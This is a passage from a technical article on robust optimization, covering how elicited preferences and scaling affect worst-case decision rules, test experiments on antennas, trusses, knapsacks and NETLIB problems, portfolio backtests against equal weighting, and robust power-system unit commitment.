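A truthful answer can also lead to a cut that removes the true list of rises. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the simulated investor answered truthfully, but the first two cuts both removed the true list, because the approximation with straight segments ranked the sure amount and the gamble differently from the curve it approximated. Starting a new segment at each amount that appears in a question fixes this by making the approximation exact there, but it adds unknowns as the questioning goes on.

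People also make mistakes, but *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) assumes that their answers are consistent, meaning that at least one utility function fits them all. If somebody's answers imply first that w is at least 0.6 and later that it is at most 0.5, the set is empty and the worst-case rule cannot be applied. The planner can tell from the empty set that something is wrong.

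A single wrong answer may go undetected. Suppose the true weight is 0.55, but the person says that it is at least 0.6. If the planner keeps halving the remaining range, every later question asks whether the weight is above some value higher than 0.6, and the person truthfully answers no. The range shrinks toward 0.6 without a contradiction. Efficient questioning makes undetected mistakes more likely because it never returns to a part of the set that an earlier answer removed. Zhang and colleagues leave such errors to future work but point to earlier methods that allow for them, including a probabilistic version of the polyhedral method and a robust method by Bertsimas and O'Hair.

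In the emergency department study, Boresta and colleagues asked two language models to choose between pairs of configurations, described by average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. Each pair appeared in both orders. The smaller model chose the same configuration both times for only 19% to 26% of the pairs, depending on its assigned role, and mostly picked whichever came first. In six of 30 further checks, it chose an option that was worse on both criteria, always when that option came first.

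If such answers were treated as inequalities, opposite answers about one pair would leave only the weight at which the two configurations are equally good, and opposite answers about a second pair would usually rule out that weight too. Boresta and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that allows for the effect of order. For two of the smaller model's three roles, the resulting interval for the weight on waiting time ran from 0 to 1, so the answers put no limit on it. The larger model's answers limited the weight more, with an interval of 0.58 to 0.80 in the best case.

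### Scales and zero points

All these results depend on how the planner measures each criterion. The table shows which of the three original options each rule picks when the set contains every possible weight. In the second column of results, the planner multiplies the scores on the second criterion by 10, as if switching from centimeters to millimeters. In the third, the planner adds 10 to those scores.

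| Rule | Original scores | Second criterion × 10 | Second criterion + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest lowest value | B | A | A |
| Smallest largest regret | B | C | B |
| Highest worst ratio | B | B | A |

Adding 10 to every option's score on a criterion doesn't affect regret, because at any given weight it raises every option's total by the same amount, but it does affect the worst-case rule, because that amount depends on the weight. Changing a criterion's units affects both rules.

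The last rule comes from *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*. It divides an option's weighted sum by the highest weighted sum available at the same weights, and picks the option whose lowest ratio is highest. When the set contains all weights, an option's lowest ratio can be found by dividing its score on each criterion by the best score on that criterion and taking the smallest result. Option B scores 6 on both criteria, where the best scores are 10 and 9, so it achieves at least 60% of the best possible result whatever the weights. These ratios stay the same if a criterion's units change, but they can change if its zero point moves.

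Even when the units and zero points are agreed, the choice can depend on how the weighted sum is scaled. In the earlier example, with weights between 0.3 and 0.9, the worst-case rule picked B and the regret rule picked A. Dividing each weighted sum by w expresses it in points of the first criterion and leaves the ranking at every weight unchanged, so the set still contains the same preferences. But the lowest values are now 10.2 for A, 6.7 for B and 4 for C, so the worst-case rule picks A. The largest regrets are 9.3, 4 and 6.2, so the regret rule picks B.

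The worst-case rule compares an option's value under one set of priorities with its value under another. People's choices between options can't settle that comparison, because they would be the same on either scale. The difficulty is at least as great for an AI system's value functions, which can also be rescaled without changing any choice. The ratio rule avoids this particular problem and picks B on either scale, because dividing by w changes both parts of the ratio by the same factor.

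For utility functions over money, Armbruster and Delage offer another solution, maximizing the lowest *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that is as good as the gamble. This amount is in dollars and doesn't depend on how the planner scales u. Using it can also reverse the decision. When the planner knew only that the investor was risk averse and preferred $40 to the coin toss, the rule based on utility picked the 40% chance of $100. But an extremely risk-averse investor who fits those facts would accept a few cents in place of that gamble, so the rule based on certainty equivalents picks the $30.

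A common way to normalize criteria is to give the worst available score a 0 and the best a 1. With w = 0.6, A is still the best of the three original options under this method. But if we add a fourth option that scores −2 and 5, C becomes the best, even though nobody would choose the new option because B dominates it. The new option widens the range of the first criterion from 7 points to 12, so each point on that criterion counts for less. Boresta and colleagues avoid this by fixing the ranges in advance, at 85 to 100 minutes of waiting and 21 to 84 opening hours a week. Equal weights then always mean that one minute less of average waiting is worth 4.2 more opening hours a week, and a manager can judge whether that is right.

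## Experiments on test problems with simulated errors

Theorems can bound how often a decision fails, but how much protection worsens the objective value depends on the problem, so researchers have to measure it. They usually solve a test problem with and without protection, then add random errors from a known distribution and see how each solution performs.

### An antenna and a truss

Ben-Tal and colleagues designed an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. Its response is a weighted sum of the signals from the rings. The response should lie between 0.9 and 1 for signals arriving within 13 degrees of the antenna's axis, and should be as small as possible for signals arriving more than 20 degrees off the axis. The largest response beyond 20 degrees is the *sidelobe level*.

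The weights are settings of physical devices, which nobody can adjust perfectly. To simulate this, the researchers gave each weight an independent random error, spread evenly over ±0.1% or ±2%, and tested each design on 100 sets of errors. They built both robust designs for errors of up to 0.1%.

| Design | Sidelobe level, no errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
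| Ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Box set | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

An error of 0.1% can turn a response of 0.018 into one of 536 only if the 40 terms in the sum are huge and cancel almost exactly. Their absolute values must add up to at least 536,000. The safety margin in a robust counterpart grows with the size of the terms, so the robust designs avoid such cancellation. This also explains why they withstood errors of 2%, 20 times as large as those they were built for. At that level, the ellipsoidal design violated a required limit by at most 0.009, and the box design never violated one.

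The ellipsoidal design's sidelobe level is 3.6 times the nominal design's, and the box design's is six times. That is a very high price of robustness by the usual measure, but nobody could build the nominal antenna, so it is more useful to compare the two robust designs. The ellipsoidal design's sidelobe level is about 41% lower than the box design's, and it was nearly as reliable in these tests.

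In another example from the same paper, robustness barely reduced performance. The task was to design a truss, a frame of thin bars, that holds up a given load as stiffly as possible for its weight. Under a stray load 1% as large as the main one, the compliance of the nominal truss (a measure of how far it gives way) was 17 times as high as under the main load. The robust truss was 0.24% more compliant than the nominal truss under the main load. Across all the loads the robust truss was designed for, which included stray ones up to 10% as large as the main load, its compliance never exceeded 1.003 times that of the nominal truss under the main load. The nominal truss's own compliance rose to more than 3,360 times its main-load value under some of them.

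### Ninety problems from NETLIB

An antenna that depends on such exact cancellation could be unusual. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for the same weakness in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems. They treated equality constraints and simple fractions as exact and added random errors of 0.01% to the remaining coefficients. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side.

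One of the 13 was PILOT4, which has 1,000 variables. One of its constraints requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to be at least 23.4, and 27 of the weights are uncertain. If each uncertain weight is off by 0.01% in the worst direction, the sum falls short by 450% of the required amount. With random errors, it falls short by more than 150% in 18% of cases. As in the antenna, large terms are canceling. For such small errors to cause a 450% shortfall, the absolute values of the terms must add up to at least a million.

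For these problems, protecting against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%, and the box and ellipsoidal sets gave similar results. The fragile problems therefore had other solutions that were almost as good and far less sensitive to errors. A solver that treats the data as exact does not select for this lower sensitivity.

The price of robustness was low partly because Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated the coefficients in equality constraints as certain. An equality with uncertain coefficients usually can't hold for every value in the uncertainty set, so many of the robust problems might have had no solution if those coefficients had been uncertain too.

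### A knapsack with 200 items

Bertsimas and Sim tested their budgeted set on larger errors in 2004. In their test problem, a planner chooses among 200 items to fill a container that holds 4,000 kg. Each item has a value between 16 and 77 and an estimated weight between 20 and 29 kg, and the true weight may differ from the estimate by up to 10%. The lecture slides *The price of robustness* (2020) describe the goal as finding the most valuable load with at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit.

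Protection against every possible error reduced the value of the load by 5.5%. A budget Γ of about 37 kept the violation probability at or below 0.57% and reduced the value by only 1.54%. Even the 5.5% loss is smaller than the 10% error in the weights, because planning for weights 10% above the estimates uses up about 9% of the capacity and the planner can leave out the items worth least for their weight.

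Bertsimas and Sim also applied the budgeted set to PILOT4, with errors of up to 2%. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%, and accepting a realistic chance of violation reduced this loss only slightly. They attributed this to the small number of uncertain coefficients in each constraint. With 27 coefficients, limiting the chance of violation to 1% requires a Γ of about 13, nearly half the number of coefficients. If a few large terms dominate the constraint, the 13 largest can account for almost the whole box margin.

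### When a larger budget makes the plan worse

The third test used the 150-share problem from the section on theory, where riskier shares have higher expected returns. An investor who asked for more protection by raising Γ from 40 to 45 got a portfolio with a lower average return and nearly twice the spread in returns.

This happens because the best portfolio changes abruptly. For Γ from 18 to 40, it contains all 150 shares, with less money in the riskier ones, and has an expected return of 16.8%. Its guaranteed return falls by about 0.1 percentage points for each unit increase in Γ. Just above 40, that guaranteed return drops below 12.7%, the guaranteed return of the safest share alone. The robust solution then puts all the money into that share, and the expected return falls to 15%.

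If each share is equally likely to end up at the top or bottom of its range, the safest share returns 12.7% half the time, while the diversified portfolio returns that little in fewer than one in a thousand cases. A Γ of about 30 is enough for a 1% tolerance, so an investor who chooses 45 loses diversification to guard against combinations of errors that almost never occur.

### Comparing shapes on the same data

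A planner can also build an uncertainty set from observed weights. Cheramin, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization Using Scenario-Induced Uncertainty Sets*, compared several ways to build such sets on a similar 200-item knapsack problem. They drew 10,000 lists of weights at a time from a normal distribution, with the weights of neighboring items correlated in pairs.

The smallest of their sets was the convex hull, which contains the sampled lists and all weighted averages of them. The box ran from the lowest to the highest observed weight of each item. They also tried a rotated box, with sides along the main directions in which the data vary, and the overlap of the two boxes. The table shows how far the load's value fell below its value under the convex hull.

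| Set | Capacity 3,000, no correlation | Capacity 3,000, correlation −0.8 | Capacity 5,000, no correlation | Capacity 5,000, correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 11.9% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Rotated box | 12.9% | 9.3% | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| Overlap | 11.1% | 7.9% | 5.0% | 1.9% |

The rotated box helps most when errors within a pair tend to cancel, a pattern an ordinary box can't represent. At a capacity of 3,000, it gave a less valuable load than the ordinary box whenever the correlation was −0.2 or higher, although Cheramin and colleagues describe it as less conservative. The convex hull always gave the most valuable load, but took 11 to 12 minutes to solve, compared with a tenth of a second for the box.

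At a capacity of 4,000, the box gave up about 10% of the value, much more than the 5.5% that Bertsimas and Sim gave up for full protection. Each weight had the same standard deviation as if its errors had been spread evenly over ±10%. But the most extreme of 10,000 normal draws is typically about 22% from the average, so the box was more than twice as wide as that range, and collecting more data would have widened it further.

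Cheramin and colleagues report the value of each load and the time needed to find it, but not how often the load would exceed the capacity with new weights. All the other sets contain the convex hull, so they could not have produced a more valuable load. The results therefore show how much load value is lost to the extra protection, but not whether that protection was needed.

In the team's other test, on a power grid, the worst-case cost of a day's electricity was up to 2.2 times as high under the box as under the convex hull. But the model's operator chooses the output of every plant after learning the whole day's demand, so the set changes the estimate of the worst cost without changing what the operator does.

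### The 2026 knapsack tests

Bertsimas and colleagues compared their decision-weighted margin (see the section on theory) with the older set that limits the plain sum of the errors. They used 16,000 knapsack problems with a 5% tolerance. Every item had an average weight of 10, with a standard deviation between 1 and 5. Each problem had 25 to 250 items, and the container could hold 20% to 80% of them at their average weights.

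| Share of items in the nominal plan | Share with the new margin | Share with the older set | Gain in value from the new margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5% | 15.2% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 35.7% | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| 60% | 54.7% | 41.7% | 23.7% |
| 80% | 73.4% | 58.2% | 17.9% |

The new margin increased the value of the load by 20.9% on average. With the older set, the load exceeded the limit in at most 0.1% of cases on average for each of three error distributions, although the planner would have accepted 5%.

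The older set did so badly because it usually acted as a box. When the container had room for at most 60% of the items, the limit on the plain sum never affected the best plan, because light items left out of the container could offset heavy ones inside it. Only the separate limits on each item mattered. The 20.9% therefore mostly reflects the difference between a box and an ellipsoid. As the theory predicts, it grew from 16.6% with 25 items to 24.4% with 250, as more independent errors canceled, and it grew with stricter tolerances, from 16.4% at a 10% tolerance to 28.8% at 1%.

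Some of the gain comes from the new margin's weaker guarantee. When the errors were skewed, with occasional very heavy items, the average violation probability exceeded 5% in ten of the 16 combinations of problem size and capacity, and reached 6% in one. The approximation was least reliable for loads of about four items. The researchers suggest a slightly larger margin in such cases.

### Good sets that contain no data

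Kurtz and van Parys used trial and error to look for the best size of an ellipsoidal set. In their test problem, a planner buys up to 100 units of each of 50 items, whose costs are uncertain, to meet a total requirement as cheaply as possible. They drew 5,000 cost vectors from a normal distribution, used 4,000 to build ellipsoids of different sizes around the average, and tested the resulting plans on the other 1,000. They repeated this for 25 combinations of problem and data.

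The largest ellipsoid contained 99% of the 4,000 training vectors. The best trade-offs between average and worst cost came from ellipsoids at most 12% as large, measured by squared distance from the center. Beyond about 17%, enlarging the ellipsoid raised both costs. The ellipsoids that performed well contained none of the training vectors.

As the theory section explained, a set can contain almost no data and still protect a decision well. The largest ellipsoid here extends about 8.7 standard deviations from the center, and the one with 17% of its size extends about 3.6. Fewer than one vector in ten million falls inside the smaller one, because 50 independent errors are almost never all small at once. But a plan's cost is a single number, and it rises more than 3.6 standard deviations above its average less than once in 5,000 cases.

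We can roughly predict the best size. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed costs is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The ellipsoid that minimizes the cost at that level is about 14% of the largest one's size, between the 12% and 17% that Kurtz and van Parys found. With more test vectors, the highest cost would typically be further above the average, so the best ellipsoid would be larger. For a planner who cares about the 90th percentile instead, the best size is about 2% of the largest.

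These calculations are possible only because the costs came from a known distribution. They don't help a planner who has a machine-learning forecast of unknown quality, the case Kurtz and van Parys designed their regret method for.

### Why the price varies so much

Some of the variation comes from researchers using different baselines. The 1% limit for NETLIB is a loss relative to the nominal solution, while the 20.9% in the 2026 tests is a gain over another robust plan. In those tests, with room for 60% of the items, plans made with the older set left out about 30% of the items in the nominal plan, and plans made with the new margin left out about 9%.

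The errors also differ greatly in size. In PILOT4, the price was at most 1% for errors of 0.1%, but 7.11% for errors of 2%. In the 2004 knapsack, the standard deviation of a weight was probably around 6% of its average, and in the 2026 tests it was 10% to 50%. A badly shaped set can waste more capacity when errors are large, especially if they are also numerous and independent.

But the size of the errors can't explain the truss result, where the design withstood large stray loads with a loss of 0.24%. In that problem, a slightly different arrangement of bars was nearly as stiff under the main load and could resist forces from other directions. In the container problem, every kilogram the planner reserves for errors is unavailable for valuable items, and choosing items with more predictable weights recovers only part of the loss. Protection therefore tends to reduce performance only slightly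 when the nominal problem has many solutions of almost equal value, some of them much less sensitive to errors than others, and to reduce it much more when the margin uses up a scarce resource.

### Errors drawn from the model behind the set

In most of these experiments, the simulated errors met the assumptions researchers had used to build the set or choose its size. The antenna tests used independent errors, the case the ellipsoidal design was meant for. If a shared fault made every weight 0.1% too high, the whole response would rise by 0.1%. The nominal antenna would then have a sidelobe level of about 0.018, as planned, and there would be little reason to use a robust one. An engineer can't learn from the simulation which kind of error real devices have.

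A shared error does harm in the knapsack problem, as it did for the lorry. Suppose one faulty scale had weighed all 200 items in the 2004 test, with an error equally likely to be anywhere between −10% and 10%. The load that had at most a 0.57% chance of exceeding the limit if errors were independent would then exceed it more than a third of the time. A simulation with independent errors would never reveal this, however many times the researcher ran it.

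The 2026 tests go a little further by testing the same plans on normal, two-point and skewed errors. In all three cases, the errors were independent and had exactly the averages and standard deviations that the researchers used to calculate the margin. In practice, the planner has to estimate those numbers. If the estimated standard deviations were 20% too low, a plan meant to fail at most 5% of the time would fail about 9.4% of the time, even with normal errors.

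## Tests on historical stock-market data

Unlike in the experiments described so far, researchers running a *backtest* on past share prices can't choose how the errors are distributed. They choose a portfolio using only the returns up to a certain month, look up what it earned the next month, and repeat until the data run out. This is a hard test for any optimizer, because the assets that look best are often the ones whose returns the investor has overestimated.

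### Picking the luckiest estimates

Suppose ten shares all have an expected return of 0.7% a month, and their returns vary independently with a standard deviation of 5%. An investor who doesn't know the expected returns estimates each one from ten years of monthly data, with a standard error of 5/√120, or 0.46 percentage points. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. If the investor picks the share with the highest estimate, that estimate averages about 1.4% a month, twice the true figure. With 50 shares, it averages about 1.7%.

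These errors do more damage if the investor can also sell short, which means selling borrowed shares to profit when their price falls. In the *mean-variance* model that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, the investor chooses portfolio weights w to maximize

w·μ − (γ/2)·(w·Σw),

where μ is the list of expected returns, Σ is the covariance matrix and γ measures aversion to risk. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give the example of two assets that both return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio has half the money in each. But if the investor estimates the first return at 9%, the model recommends putting 635% of the money into the first asset and selling short 535% in the second. By the investor's estimates, this portfolio returns 14.4% a year. It really returns 8%, like any other mix of the two, and its standard deviation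 is 26% instead of 20%.

### Uncertainty sets for expected returns

A robust investor protects the portfolio against errors in μ, the estimated expected returns. *Robust portfolio selection problems* (Goldfarb and Iyengar, 2003) models returns with a few market factors and uses the confidence regions from a regression as uncertainty sets. *Robust Asset Allocation* (Tütüncü and Koenig, 2004) gives each expected return and covariance its own range and finds the mix of assets with the best worst case.

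For an ellipsoidal set around the estimates μ̂, with a shape matrix V and a size κ, the worst-case expected return is

μ̂·w − κ√(w·Vw).

*Sparsity Regularized and Robust Mean Variance Portfolio Selection Under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty* (2026) uses this formula to find robust portfolios with few assets. The last term penalizes the portfolio, and the shape of the uncertainty set determines which portfolios it penalizes least. In the table, the investor must put all the money into risky assets.

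| Set for the expected returns | Penalty | Portfolio when the set is very large |
|---|---|---|
| Box with the same range for every asset | Proportional to the sum of the absolute weights | Best mean-variance portfolio without short sales |
| Ball | Proportional to √(w₁² + ... + wₙ²) | Equal weights |
| Ellipsoid based on sampling error | Proportional to the portfolio's standard deviation | Lowest variance |

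Equal weighting needs no data, and it is also the robust portfolio for an investor who thinks expected returns could be almost anything. But if the ranges in the box differ between assets, a large box can favor the single safest asset, as in the simulated 150-share problem. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives the ball's penalty from a set of distributions around a forecast and trains a model to choose a larger radius when the forecast is less reliable.

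In the two-asset example, an uncertainty set shaped like a ball with a radius of one percentage point changes the weights from 635% and −535% to 93% and 7%. An ellipsoid based on ten years of data and extending two standard errors in every direction changes them only to 294% and −194%, even though it contains the true returns. In the worst case, about nine-tenths of the squared error that this ellipsoid allows is error in the return the two assets share, which leaves little for error in the difference between their returns, and the investor is betting on that difference.

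An investor who can also hold cash responds to this kind of ellipsoid by shrinking all the risky holdings. The *Sharpe ratio* is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation. If the best mix of risky assets has an estimated monthly Sharpe ratio of ŝ, based on M months of data, the investor multiplies each risky holding by 1 − κ/(ŝ√M), or holds only cash if that factor is negative. With a ratio of 0.2 and 120 months of data, the investor keeps 54% of each holding when κ is 1 and 9% when κ is 2. The proportions among the risky assets stay the same, so the investor holds less of a mix that may be badly chosen.

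### Fourteen models against equal weights

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 models with the *1/N rule*, which puts the same amount into each of N assets. The models include the original mean-variance model, Bayesian models that adjust the estimates toward a common value or a theory of asset prices, models that restrict the estimates or ignore expected returns, models that limit short sales, and mixtures of portfolios. The seven datasets contain monthly returns on US sectors and industries, national stock indexes, and groups of US shares sorted by company size and by book value relative to price. Each month, the researchers estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, formed the portfolios, and recorded the next month's return.

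The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios from the 2006 draft, some of which differ from the published ones. It leaves out one dataset whose results were nearly the same as another's.

| Dataset (number of assets) | Mean-variance with hindsight | Mean-variance | Equal weights | Minimum variance | Mean-variance, no short sales | Minimum variance, no short sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors (11) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
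| US industries (11) | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Countries (9) | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Market, size and value (3) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Size and value groups (21) | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The same groups with four factors (24) | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The mean-variance portfolio had a much higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights on most of the datasets when it was chosen with hindsight, but when it was chosen using estimates from past data, its Sharpe ratio came close to that of equal weights only on the dataset with three assets. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weights on Sharpe ratio, certainty equivalent or *turnover*, the share of the investor's money traded each month.

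Turnover under equal weights was about 2% to 3%, while the mean-variance portfolio of industries traded 13,132 times the investor's wealth in an average month. Figures this large arise partly because the researchers kept all the money in risky assets by dividing each model's holdings by their sum, which can be close to zero. They report similar conclusions for portfolios that could include cash.

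The study also indirectly compares large uncertainty sets, because equal weights, minimum variance and mean-variance without short sales are the portfolios that the sets lead to as they grow. Minimum variance had the highest Sharpe ratio of the three on four datasets, but on the other two it did far worse than equal weights, whose Sharpe ratio never fell below 0.13.

One of the 14 models was a robust portfolio proposed by Garlappi, Uppal and Wang. DeMiguel and colleagues did not report its results. They reasoned that because it is a weighted average of the mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios, its performance must lie between theirs. This reasoning is wrong, because another of the 14 models mixes the same two portfolios and its Sharpe ratio sometimes fell outside their range. It was 0.255 on the three-asset dataset, above both of theirs (0.219 and 0.249), and 0.068 on the sector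 dataset, below both (0.079 and 0.082). These differences are small, so reporting the robust portfolio would probably not have changed the overall conclusion.

### How much history optimization needs

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how many months of data the mean-variance model needs before it can be expected to beat equal weights. Suppose the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the N expected returns from M months of data. The loss of utility depends on the squared errors in these estimates, measured relative to risk, and averages N/M divided by 2γ. If the best possible Sharpe ratio is s and equal weights have a ratio of e, the loss from using equal weights is s² − e², also divided by 2γ. Optimization therefore wins on average only if

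N/M < s² − e².

Values of 0.15 for s and 0.12 for e roughly match the US stock market. With 25 assets, M must exceed 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months (257 years). With 50 assets, it must exceed 6,170 months. Uncertainty about the covariances raises these figures. However, the comparison slightly favors equal weights, because it assumes that the investor divides the money between the equal-weight portfolio and cash in the best way, which depends on the true returns.

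Moving money into cash, as the ellipsoidal set implies, reduces the loss but can still leave the investor worse off than equal weights would. If the investor multiplies every holding by a fixed fraction c, the loss becomes (1 − c)²s² + c²N/M, again divided by 2γ. With 25 assets and 120 months of data, the best c is about 10%, and the loss is still 2.5 times as large as with equal weights. The investor would need about 1,980 months of data to do better. This is consistent with simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues, in which models designed for estimation error reduced the required history only moderately.

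### Longer samples and newer data

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the estimates of expected returns rather than the optimizer. They argue that a short rolling sample often gives implausible expectations and, after a bad decade, may imply that shares will keep earning less than cash. When they based expected returns on longer samples, optimized portfolios usually beat equal weights. They defended this view again in a 2025 article with the same title.

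The evidence on longer samples is mixed. DeMiguel and colleagues found that keeping all past data, instead of dropping the oldest month each time, improved the optimized portfolios only slightly. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023 and deducted trading costs of 0.5%. Keeping all past data raised the mean-variance portfolio's Sharpe ratio from 0.06 to 0.39 on the industry data, where equal weights had 0.22, but lowered it from 0.14 to 0.12 on the sector data. The industry portfolio also traded 34 times the investor's wealth in an average month, which most investors could not do.

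With ten-year samples, no model beat equal weights on every dataset. But in 19 of 72 comparisons, a model had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights, up from five in the original study. If every model were exactly as good as equal weights, luck would produce about seven such wins at the 10% significance level Gelmini and Uberti used. They think the more volatile markets of recent decades explain the increase.

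They also tested a simple rule that gives each asset an equal share of the portfolio's risk instead of an equal share of the money. It significantly beat equal weights on three of the six datasets, although on two of those three its Sharpe ratio was only about 0.01 higher.

### Robust portfolios in 2026 tests

*Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) tests distributionally robust portfolios on 476 assets from 2021 to 2025, with monthly rebalancing and trading costs of 0.1% to 0.3%. Each portfolio protects against all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance (the radius) of the observed one. Among the rebalanced portfolios, the one with a radius of 0.01 had the highest Sharpe ratio at every level of trading costs. A radius of 1 gave nearly equal weights, as expected for a large radius, but it did worse than buying equal amounts at the start and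 never trading again, because of trading costs.

The test therefore favors a small radius over a very large one, but it covers only five years. An investor in 2021 would also have had to choose the radius without seeing these results.

*Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) reports a less favorable result for 25 stocks from the Dow Jones index. Equal weights and a standard method that makes the estimated covariances less extreme each had a higher Sharpe ratio than every distributional method in the test, before and after trading costs.

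In the same paper's simulations, however, a rule that set the radius from the uncertainty in the estimated parameters brought tail risk within 0.03 to 0.07 percentage points of the best achievable. Calibration can evidently find nearly the right radius when the data come from the assumed model, but that doesn't ensure the portfolio will beat equal weights on real shares.

### What a single history can show

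A backtest can expose a bad method fairly quickly. On the industry and country data, the mean-variance portfolio did so much worse than equal weights that luck is an unlikely explanation. Small advantages are much harder to establish. If two portfolios have annual Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.6, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, it would take about 80 years of data for the expected difference in Sharpe ratios to reach two standard errors.

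Markets can change a great deal in that time. In the original study, the minimum-variance portfolio without short sales had a Sharpe ratio of 0.36 on the four-factor dataset, against 0.18 for equal weights, a highly significant difference. In Gelmini and Uberti's update, covering 1982 to 2023, its ratio was 0.14, against 0.19 for equal weights.

Researchers also try many methods on the same history. Suppose they test 20 independent strategies over ten years, and none has a true advantage over cash. On average, the best will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.6, higher than the 0.5 that DeMiguel and colleagues report for the US market. This is the same selection effect as with the ten shares, but here the researcher picks the luckiest method. It also applies to choosing the radius of an uncertainty set by backtesting.

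The choice of dataset matters too, because a rule can beat equal weights on the few datasets in a study but not on others. To avoid this sample selection bias, Li records each rule's performance on many datasets and tests the combined results. The rules include 13 that other researchers had said beat equal weights.

### When a crude rule beats a calibrated set

Equal weights ignore differences between assets, which does little harm when those differences are small or diversification makes them unimportant. DeMiguel and colleagues simulated a market in which a single factor drives all the shares and each share also varies on its own, with an annual standard deviation of about 20%. With 50 assets, equal weights had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.1466, compared with a best possible ratio of 0.1477. By their formula, the mean-variance model would need 158,043 months of data, more than 13,000 years,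 to exploit such a small difference.

They then raised each share's own variation to about 75%, far above what they observed in real markets, and reduced the number of assets to ten. The ratio for equal weights fell to 0.084. The mean-variance portfolio needed 30 years of data to reach 0.086, but the minimum-variance portfolio reached 0.132 with ten years.

Minimum variance did well because it requires estimates only of covariances, which are easier to estimate than expected returns. A calibrated set has the best chance of beating a crude rule when it relies on differences that, like the differences in risk between these shares, are large and detectable in the data. But the number of assets still matters. With 50 of these highly variable shares and ten years of data, equal weights again did better than minimum variance.

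## Simulations of power-system scheduling

Researchers test power-system schedules by simulating the grid with recorded or randomly generated wind and demand. They need a simulation because a different schedule would have changed the power flows and shortages in the historical record. An investor can test a portfolio directly on past prices, since a small purchase would barely have changed them.

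An operator has to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. Some power stations take hours to start, so the operator decides a day ahead which ones will run. This is the *unit commitment* problem. The next day, the operator adjusts the output of the running stations, which is called *dispatch*.

Suppose forecast demand for one hour tomorrow is 1,000 MW, but actual demand could be anywhere from 900 to 1,100 MW. Station A can supply up to 1,000 MW at $20 per MWh. Station B can supply up to 200 MW at $40 per MWh, but keeping it running for the hour costs another $5,000, and the station takes too long to start on the day. Each MWh of unmet demand costs $6,000.

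| Commitment | Cost if demand is 1,000 MW | Cost if demand is 1,100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| A only | $20,000 | $620,000 |
| A and B | $25,000 | $29,000 |

The nominal plan runs only A, while the robust plan runs both A and B and has a price of robustness of 25%. If demand were always either 1,000 or 1,100 MW, running B would lower the average cost as long as demand was 1,100 MW more often than about once in 120 days.

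Operators traditionally get this protection by scheduling for the forecast and requiring a set amount of spare capacity, called *reserves*. A 10% requirement would also commit station B here. But a reserve rule may not ensure that the spare capacity can deal with a particular error. B might be on the wrong side of a full transmission line or raise its output too slowly.

### Commitment first, output later

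A robust model checks the plan against specific errors. If x is the commitment, d the demand at each location and hour, and y the output of each station, the two-stage model is the adjustable robust counterpart

min over x of [c·x + max over d in D of min over y of b·y],

where y has to respect the limits on stations and power lines, given x and d. Early models used a budgeted set for D. With 100 locations and a budget of √100, for example, demand can take its worst value at ten of them in any hour.

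The usual algorithm extends the scenario-list method that Gorissen and colleagues describe. In each round, it finds the commitment with the lowest worst-case cost over the list, allowing outputs to differ between scenarios. This cost can't exceed the true worst-case cost, because the list covers only part of the set. The algorithm then searches the whole set for the demand that would make this commitment most expensive, and stops if the resulting cost is no higher than the worst-case cost over the list.

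In the example, the list starts with the forecast alone, so the first round commits only station A, at an estimated cost of $20,000. The search then finds that demand of 1,100 MW would raise the cost to $620,000. With that scenario on the list, the second round commits both stations at a cost of $29,000, and the search finds no scenario that would cost more.

Finding the worst-case demands is the hard part, because the operator's best response is a minimization inside a maximization. Duality turns the inner problem into a maximization over prices, but the objective then contains products of prices and demands. In *Adaptive Robust Optimization with Dynamic Uncertainty Sets for Multi-Period Economic Dispatch*, Lorca and Sun (2014) use a shortcut that fixes the demands to find the best prices, then fixes those prices to find the worst demands, and repeats until the cost stops rising. On 1,529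 such problems, the shortcut took 0.12 seconds on average. An exact method finished within a minute on only 257 of them, and on those the shortcut's answer was on average 3.73% from the true worst case. A plan based on the shortcut may therefore lack protection against some scenarios in the set.

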